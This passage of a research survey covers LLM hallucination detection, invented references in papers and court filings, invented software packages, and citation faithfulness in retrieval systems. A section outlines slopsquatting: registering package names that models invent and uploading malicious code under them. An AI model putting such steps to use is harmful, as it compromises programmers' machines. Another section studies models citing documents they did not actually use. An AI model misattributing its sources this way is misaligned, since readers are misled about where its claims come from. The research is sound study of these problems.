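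A probe normally requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies with closed models don't provide. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this requirement by passing the finished text through a separate open model and reading that model's vectors. On a question-answering test outside the training data, these probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943, but they did worse on dialogue and summaries.

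### Flagging invented names as the model writes

Obeso and colleagues built probes that score every token as the model produces it, so software can mark an invented name, date or citation before the answer is finished. For training data, they had models write long answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. Often only part of a phrase is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so they trained the probe to give a high score to at least one token in an invented phrase and low scores to all tokens in a real one.

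The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe is trained together with a small set of extra weights inside the model, with a penalty to limit changes in what the model writes.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Medical answers (not in training) | Trivia | Mathematics (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
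| Probe with extra weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes performed just as well on medical answers, although their training data included no medical prompts of that kind. They also worked on text from other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their result on their own model's text. However, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers, regardless of how much trivia they were trained on.

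These probes target invented things, but many factual errors involve real ones. For example, a sentence that credits a real judge with another judge's real ruling contains no invented name. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged names and dates as errors. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

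### Errors that the model repeats every time

In the Canada example, the semantic entropy would have been zero whether all ten answers were "Toronto" or all ten were "Ottawa". Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for errors that change from one sample to the next, and state that it doesn't address errors learned consistently from training data, such as common misconceptions. Outdated facts cause the same problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many goals Messi has scored this year. The model's answer and confidence stay the same as the correct number changes during the season.

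Estimates of how common such errors are vary with the definition. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. Tong and colleagues classed 47.6% of errors on TriviaQA as wrong knowledge, where the model settles on a false association, and only 2.4% as unstable inference, where small changes alter the answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's first answer. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly while the number of other errors fell sharply, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

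Part of this depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 80% and the right one 20%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all miss the right answer is 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. A temperature of 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, in effect squares and rescales each probability, so the right answer's probability drops to 6% and the chance of missing it 15 times rises to about 40%. Such cases may be common. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, models gave the right answer a probability of at least 20% in 16–47% of their hallucinations, and larger models did so more often. Sampling at a higher temperature should expose some of these errors, though it will also make some correct answers vary.

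Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on each of the two kinds of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
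| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model asked whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost guaranteed by definition, because the researchers chose the repeated errors for their lack of variation. The probes' result is more informative. They detected a good part of the errors that sampling missed, but they too were worse at distinguishing repeated errors from correct answers than at distinguishing other errors.

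Adding a second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. But much of the benefit may come from consulting a better-informed model, which the developer of the strongest available model cannot do. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B, the best combination left out the smaller model's probe. Second models with only 3 billion parameters added just one or two points.

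Rewording the question is another way to disturb a repeated error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put each question in 30 wordings, varied the instructions and sampling settings, and tested 14 methods of detecting or reducing hallucination in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. The detectors did worst on errors that no variation corrected, and signals from inside the model were the most useful for those. Kim and colleagues call these errors confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that change at random. The detectors gave their highest scores to questions that the model never got right but on which it expressed doubt at least once. Inviting the model to answer "I don't know" might catch many of these without a detector.

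Tong and colleagues remove single phrases from the question instead. In their example, a model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was on the Warner Bros. label but not associated with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, who was associated with them, perhaps because its training tied him more closely to the label. The first answer was probably wrong if removing the label's name makes the model switch to Stewart. When the first answer is right, removing the deciding phrase tends to leave the model unsure between the two. A classifier trained on the effects of these removals scored 0.91 on questions where the model had the necessary knowledge, compared with 0.59 for SelfCheckGPT. The classifier scored 0.93 on new subjects. The full method requires a rival answer to compare, access to the model's input vectors and many runs per question, and it was weaker on mathematics, at 0.75.

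### Cost, access and long answers

In their survey, Kang and colleagues tested many detectors on Llama 3 8B under the same conditions. For biographies, they split each text into claims and scored each claim separately.

| Detector | Access needed | Extra work per answer | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted token probabilities (MARS) | Token probabilities | Little | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
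| Confidence stated by the model | Text only | One short request | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities | Several answers and many comparisons | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | Internal vectors, labelled answers | Almost none | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Of the four methods, the probe does best on short answers and worst on biographies, where all four score about the same and none does well. Obeso and colleagues' much higher scores on long answers suggest that training the probe on long answers would fix this, but that costs more because a person or a model has to check every name in them. A developer who has the weights and can pay for labels should probably use a probe. Someone with access only through a company's interface can sample several answers, ask the model to state its confidence, or run a probe on a second model.

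### Choosing a threshold

A detector's score is useful only if it changes what the system does, such as showing a warning, running a web search, or withholding the answer. A lower threshold for acting catches more errors but also flags more correct answers. To minimize expected harm, the system should act when the probability of an error is above 1/(1 + L), where L is how many times worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

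The right threshold therefore depends on the action. An unnecessary search does little harm. If a missed error does 20 times as much, and the search would correct it, the system should search whenever the risk of error is above about 5%. Withholding a correct answer does more harm than an unnecessary search, because the user loses the answer. If a missed error is only three times as bad as losing a correct answer, the system should withhold answers with a risk of error above 25%.

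This rule requires the score to be a real probability, and most detectors' scores are not. Developers have to convert them to probabilities using labelled examples, and the conversion can fail on new material. *Grounding Probes* warns in its limitations section that users must set a new threshold if their texts contain a different share of errors.

The proportion of warnings that are justified also depends on how common errors are. Obeso and colleagues' stronger probe flagged 72% of the invented names and dates in long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the real ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 names and dates.

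| Invented, per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Real ones flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 56 | 80 | 64% |
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 95 | 27% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 7% |

A detector whose warnings are mostly correct for a model that often invents names will give mostly false warnings for a model that rarely does. As models improve, a detector needs a much lower false-alarm rate for users to keep taking its warnings seriously.

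Withholding answers has a similar drawback. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B stop and abstain on SimpleQA as soon as the probe scored any token above a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of its correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for ordinary use. Running a search on the flagged questions might let the model keep those answers.

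## Invented references, court cases and software packages

When a model names a source, a reader can check whether it exists without estimating the model's uncertainty. Papers, court rulings and software packages are usually listed in some catalogue, and a search takes seconds. Invented names are therefore the easiest hallucinations to count, and researchers can count them in published papers and filed legal briefs as well as in test answers. This section compares the names models give with what exists in the world.

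### Why names are easy to invent

References follow fixed patterns. An academic reference lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and an American court citation gives the parties, a volume, an abbreviation for the series of reports and a page. A model can learn these patterns from millions of examples without learning any particular reference. It can also fill each position with something plausible, such as a researcher who works on the subject and a journal that publishes on it.

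An invented reference can consist of real parts in the wrong combination. Suppose that a topic has 20 plausible authors, 50 plausible titles, 10 journals and 10 years, which make 100,000 possible references. Even if all 50 titles belong to real papers, each by one author, only one combination in 2,000 is correct. Kalai and colleagues' bound predicts many errors in this kind of situation.

Reports of "fake citations" often mix up three errors, which take different amounts of work to find.

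| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Real authors' names on a paper nobody wrote | Search a catalogue |
| The source exists but the details are wrong | The right title with the wrong year or co-author | Compare the reference with the catalogue entry |
| The source exists but does not say what the writer claims | A real ruling cited for a quotation it does not contain | Read the source |

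For this reason, HalluHard's judge checks separately whether a reference exists and whether it supports the claim. The last error can survive a correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the real cases he had cited. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the rulings, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

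### Nonexistent references in published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for nonexistent titles among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. Many of the rest were references to news reports and other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. After a language model had removed or repaired these, 1.54% were still unmatched, and a Google Scholar search then found some of those.

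A reference without a match is not necessarily a model's invention. Nonexistent references circulated before language models did, as aarontay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, which discusses one with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't try to classify single references. They estimate the share that language models invented as:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

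For example, if 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.9% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.4%. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Papers | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
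| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science and law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues extend these trends to December and estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August count, which was apparently scaled up from the sample, comes from PubMed Central, so the total depends heavily on that one collection.

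Most affected papers contained only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference but no more than 10% unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. This suggests that authors accept a model's suggestions without checking all of them, and that papers written carelessly from start to finish are a small part of the problem. Invented references were more common in fields where abstracts used more wording typical of language models (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields). They were also more common in papers by small teams and by people who had published little.

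Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. A well-known researcher's name looks plausible on many papers that the researcher didn't write.

The estimate is probably too low for the problem as a whole. It covers only titles, so it leaves out real papers with wrong details and real papers cited for claims they don't make. The Google Scholar step also accepts any title that several other papers cite, so an invented reference stops counting once enough papers have copied it. The estimate could also err in the other direction, because the method attributes the whole increase to language models, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it. Still, a separate study from Columbia University and other institutions found that invented references in biomedical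 papers had increased more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

### How often models invent references on request

The rates are much higher when researchers take references straight from a model, with no author to discard the bad ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate, biomedicine and AI, and compared the 69,557 references they gave with three catalogues. None of the models could search. Each reference got a score from 0 to 100:

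score = 0.6 × title match + 0.2 × author match + 0.2 × year match

Naser counted a reference as real if it scored 80 or above and as hallucinated if it scored lower. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with an average of 41.7% over all references. The table breaks down that average, using figures calculated from the published shares.

| Score | Naser's description | Share of all references |
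|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | Confirmed | 58.3% |
| 65–79 | Probably real | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | Corrupted version of a real title | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | Loosely based on a real work | 2.0% |
| Below 30 | Resembles nothing in the catalogues | 2.5% |

More than half of the "hallucinated" references were therefore probably real papers with errors in the entry. Another model with web search checked 75 of these and judged 71 to be genuine. If these references count as real, the average falls to 17.4%. The score also doesn't clearly separate nonexistent sources from real ones with wrong details. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes, but if the year is also wrong, it scores 60 and counts as hallucinated.

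The prompts affected the results. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, and a model that could recall only five such papers could not follow both instructions. Requests for recent work produced more hallucinated references than requests for classic work (74.1% against 55.0%), as one would expect if models recall often-cited papers best. Both figures are above the overall average, so the average must include easier material, probably the prompts in which models chose from a supplied list of papers.

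None of the 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for references contained one. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. But those questions came with instructions not to cite papers, so the result mostly shows that the models complied. A fair test would have used instructions that didn't mention citations.

Agreement between models was a good sign that a reference was real. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a catalogue, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Repetition by a single model was almost as good a sign. When a model received the same request three times, 88.9% of the titles that appeared at least twice matched, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Semantic entropy also relies on agreement between repeated answers.

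The rise from 16.5% to 95.6% exaggerates the benefit, because the lower figure covers only titles that no other model gave. On average, 58.3% of all of a single model's references were confirmed. Some of the agreement may also come from the prompts that offered every model the same list of real papers. Filtering references by agreement between models also keeps famous papers and discards obscure ones, which a researcher may need most. A nonexistent paper that many authors have cited could still pass the filter, because several models could have learned it from the same pages.

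In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from Walters and Wilder (2023), who asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. Turner (2026), in an article also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented citations for leading models as at or approaching zero.

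The two studies are compatible, mainly because they tested different models. Naser left out the largest models and those built for reasoning, and every model in that audit was at least several months older than the ones Queen and Zou single out. In both of Naser's comparisons within a model family, the larger version did better. Newer versions were not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5.

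The studies also use different standards. Naser's headline rates include real papers with faulty entries, whereas Walters and Wilder's 55% referred to works that don't exist. Queen and Zou class a finding as expired when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less, so a finding of 55% could expire with the rate still at 11%. They note that some models still invent citations, and in their results errors on niche subjects had weakened but not expired. Leading models asked for well-known papers now seldom give nonexistent ones, but the same isn't true of small models asked about recent work in a narrow field.

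In *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026), the share of suggested citations that matched a record in the Dimensions database varied widely by model, from 39.5% to 81.9%. Some of the unmatched citations may be real works that the database lacks.

Naser trained a classifier to check references from their text alone, without searching a catalogue. It separated confirmed references from the rest with an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for a model left out of its training. Its most useful clues concerned the authors. For example, only 5% of hallucinated references contained "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. A classifier like this can be used to choose which references to look up first, but a catalogue search is more reliable and takes little effort. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests reference checkers on 14 types of bad reference, with separate tests for papers from 2024 and 2025. The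 dates matter because a language model checking from memory may not recognise a genuine paper published after its training data ended.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and there were 117 cases in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

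That explanation fits Queen and Zou's results, but the database can't confirm it. A case enters only if somebody notices the error and a court writes about it in a decision that Charlotin can find. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Fewer cases could mean fewer invented citations, more lawyers who check before filing, or judges who no longer find the matter worth a written decision. The database also doesn't count filings that used AI without error, so it can't give an error rate.

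Counts of British cases depend on what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 in October 2026 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year, which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found by searching published judgments. The search also covered undisclosed use of AI and other problems, so not every case involves an invented source. In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement meant to make readers weep.

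A nonexistent case in a brief doesn't prove that a model invented it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes State v. Smith, a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of December 4, 2026, about an appeal brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer admitted she hadn't checked them properly but said no generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court did not decide where the citations came from, yet an AI incident tracker listed generative AI as the system involved. Before 2023, a false citation would have suggested a copying error or fraud, and both explanations remain possible.

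People without lawyers account for most of this year's AI errors in British courts, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. The report concerns a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented precedent in the High Court. The precedent apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, so she may not have meant to use a chatbot.

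The penalties have become serious, and they can fall on the client:

- Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on September 30, 2026 that a request for permission to appeal was inadmissible. The law requires a lawyer to represent the person appealing, and Albrecht (2026), in *BAG*, reports that a brief with AI-invented decisions did not meet this requirement. Littler's *Germany* draws the lesson that, without independent review by a lawyer, a client may have no further way to appeal.
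- Germany's Federal Court of Justice has warned lawyers that appeals on points of law could fail in the same way, according to BRAK's *BGH warnt Anwälte vor blinder Übernahme aus KI-Texten*.
- The Bavarian Constitutional Court charged its maximum fee of 3,000 euros over a brief with invented judgments, as Schebitz (2026) reports in *KI-Schriftsatz*.
- In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that three of his filings contained fictitious or inaccurate citations and holdings.

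The Nebraska court held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, so it matters much less where an error came from.

### Invented software packages

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages, which are bundles of code that others have published in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package under any name that is still free. When a model writes code that requires a nonexistent package, the usual result is an error message. But an attacker can exploit the mistake in a few steps:

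1. The attacker asks models many programming questions and notes the invented package names that keep coming back.
2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads malicious code under it.
3. A programmer, or an AI agent with permission to install software, gets the same name from a model and installs the package. The malicious code then runs on that computer.

Attackers can register a package name that a model has invented and publish malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. It differs from the older practice of registering common misspellings because the model, rather than the user, makes the mistake, and may make the same one for thousands of users.

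In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models name software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages named in the code against the registries. Of 2.23 million mentions, 19.7% were of packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models with public weights. These rates are minimums because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

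An attacker needs invented package names that recur, and many did. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Repetition is good evidence that an academic title is real, according to Naser's audit, but it would be poor evidence that a package is real.

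These models are now old. Queen and Zou found that the effect had weakened by September 2026 but not disappeared, unlike invented citations, which they class as expired. Even a low rate is useful to an attacker, who has to register only one invented package name that enough people receive. When agents install packages without asking, programmers also lose a chance to notice an odd name.

The best-known incident was a 2024 demonstration by the security researcher Bar Lanyado, who found that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called "huggingface-cli". He registered the name with an empty package, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The name is convincing because Hugging Face is a real company with a command-line tool, and "cli" is the usual abbreviation for one. A malicious version could have reached many of the same computers.

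Checking each name against the registry before installation catches invented packages, unless an attacker has already registered the name. A better check also considers when the package first appeared, who publishes it and how many established projects depend on it. An organization can go further and allow installation only from a list of reviewed packages, though this causes some delay when a programmer needs a new one. Running unfamiliar code in an isolated environment limits the damage if these checks fail.

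### Whether people notice

Moderation, peer review and editing catch only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined nearly 31,000 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that invented references were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of invented references get past moderation. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. The top-ranked tenth of journals had fewer invented references than the others, but a journal's rank made little difference across most of the rankings.

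ArXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and reviewers probably seldom search for every title in one, so these figures don't show that reviewers looked for the references and failed to find them. A reader who recognizes an author and finds the title plausible has little reason to suspect a reference. Courts have an advantage because the opposing side has a list of the cited cases and gains from looking up every one.

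Professional training doesn't reliably protect people either. The lawyer in Brinsa's account chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. In a study from Lille, 44% of junior doctors believed in an invented disease. The prosecutor and the Nebraska lawyer also had strong reasons to get their citations right, and could have checked them by searching for the name of each case.

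## Citing documents in the prompt, and whether the model used them

When a model cites a document from its prompt, the document nearly always exists, because the software retrieved it before the model answered. But the document may not support the claim it is cited for. It may also support the claim without having influenced the model, in which case the attribution is corroborative but not contributive.

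### How systems attach citations

Many systems number the retrieved passages and tell the model to include the numbers in its answer as it writes. Others take a finished answer and search for a passage that fits each sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since that search played no part in producing the answer. Some systems fall in between, such as Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere trained to give sourced answers. It first picks relevant documents, then writes an answer without citations, and finally rewrites the answer with citations.

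A system can also require a quotation with each citation, as in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), where the model supplies a snippet of the document as evidence. A text search can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, and the reader can check a sentence instead of a page. Someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. The quotation also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, because the model could have written the claim from its weights and then copied a matching sentence.

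### Citation recall and precision

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) set the standard that most later tests follow. It defines a statement as "attributable to identified sources" if, roughly, those sources alone support it.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the idea into an automatic benchmark called ALCE. A classifier judges whether the cited passages entail each sentence, which gives two scores:

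- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. A citation fails if the sentence is not fully supported. It also fails if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other citations would be enough without it.

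Suppose a model answers a question about the Brooklyn Bridge from three passages. Passage 1 gives the opening date, passage 2 names the places the bridge connects, and passage 3 describes Emily Roebling's work on it.

| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1883 and connects Manhattan and Brooklyn. | 1, 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
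| Emily Roebling supervised much of its construction. | 3, 1 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It was then the longest suspension bridge in the world. | 2 | No | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 67%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. Neither passage alone supports the whole first sentence, but together they do, so both citations count. The last sentence is true, but passage 2 does not give the bridge's length. Deleting that sentence would raise recall to 100% and precision to 75%, but make the answer less informative. A system can score even higher by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

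In 2023, ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% and a citation precision of 72.5% on one of ALCE's question sets when it cited passages while answering. When it answered from its weights alone, and software attached the best-matching passage afterwards, both scores fell to 26.7%. These answers were nearly as accurate, but their wording often didn't resemble any of the retrieved passages, which made a match hard to find.

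The classifier agreed with human judges on 85.1% of recall verdicts and 77.6% of precision verdicts. It can't detect partial support, and developers can overfit to it. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the sample people also judged, this selection raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

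According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later researchers proposed using language models instead of entailment classifiers as judges, and began scoring individual claims instead of whole sentences. If a sentence makes three claims and its citations support only two, ALCE gives it a recall of zero, while its claim-level score is two thirds.

### Audits of search assistants and research agents

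In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines, according to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) audited search engines along with research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Some research agents cited very thoroughly, but many of their statements had no support in the sources they listed.

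*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results from two other benchmarks. On 100 PhD-level research tasks from 2025, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search assistant Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These results suggest that a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence of a high score on another. They don't show that agents got worse, because the tasks and scoring rules differ.

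Research agents often divide the work among several models, and a citation can be lost or changed when one model passes its notes to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that paraphrased a note about Berkshire's 1992 shareholder letter but dropped the citation. In another report, the final text cited a survey of central banks for figures that the notes had credited to a different World Bank document. In both cases the notes included a source that a reader of the report could not have found.

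The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran its 2025 study of news answers with the BBC, following a BBC study from February of that year. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports 2,709 answers, fewer than the 3,000 or more in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

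The journalists found significant problems in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. EBU and BBC report significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in less than 25% of the answers from each of the other assistants. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so the overall 31% describes none of the four well.

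These figures aren't comparable with citation precision, because "sourcing" covered more than whether a source supports a claim. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study includes categories for invented links, sources that are hard to open, and stories credited to the wrong outlet. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so its rates may no longer hold.

### Support without use

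These audits don't test whether a model used the page it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If a model answers from its weights and then cites a document because it matches the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalization. The answer looks the same whether or not the model used the document, so researchers have to change the prompt to find out.

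Researchers gave Command R+ questions with five Wikipedia passages each and noted the phrases it attached citations to, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added one of these phrases to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for that phrase 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

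Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B and added a control, which measures how often the model cites the same document with nothing pasted into it. The control matters most for documents that the first answer had already cited. The model cited these somewhere in its new answer 79–90% of the time after text was pasted into them, but this doesn't show that the pasted text caused the citations. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected the documents for being cited.

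When Khan and Bhuyan pasted a phrase into a relevant document that the model had not cited, the model moved its citation to that document for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) across three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control rate was essentially zero, since removing the pasted phrase restores the original prompt. In one case, they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then cited the cartoon for Ledger's role in *The Dark Knight*, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

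The control rate was zero, so the control doesn't explain why 13% is far below the earlier 57%. Counting cases where the phrase did not reappear would lower the 57% to roughly 36–40%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, prompts and phrases, so neither figure is a general rate for language models.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None was more faithful, and one was slightly worse on web pages. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The result isn't surprising, because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

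Both experiments show that a model can cite a document because it contains matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from the model's weights. The model may have read the article on Ledger and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the cartoon summary did contain the words after they pasted them in, so citing it could count as following instructions.

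Abbas and colleagues replaced a value, often a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and their titles, then asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, that value must have come from its weights. This happened in 1.2% of the cases they could classify for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of these answers, about the same share as for answers taken from the passages.

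The rate depended on the size of the change. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. An early version of the test left the titles unedited, so the title "2016 Summer Olympics" could appear above a passage that gave the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment classifiers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cited passage in their test contradicted those answers. A careful reader would have caught the error, but the classifiers missed the altered value.

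The test may also miss some use of memory. Qwen2.5 7B could produce 220 of the original values without any documents, yet it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. In an unaltered prompt, its memory and the passage would have agreed and either might have been enough, so there may be no clear answer as to which one it used. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead replaces the activity of single attention heads and MLP sublayers to see which ones affect citation.

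### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ignore the citations that a model writes and measure how its answer depends on each part of the prompt. Their method has six steps:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences, and choose a statement from the model's answer.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened prompts.
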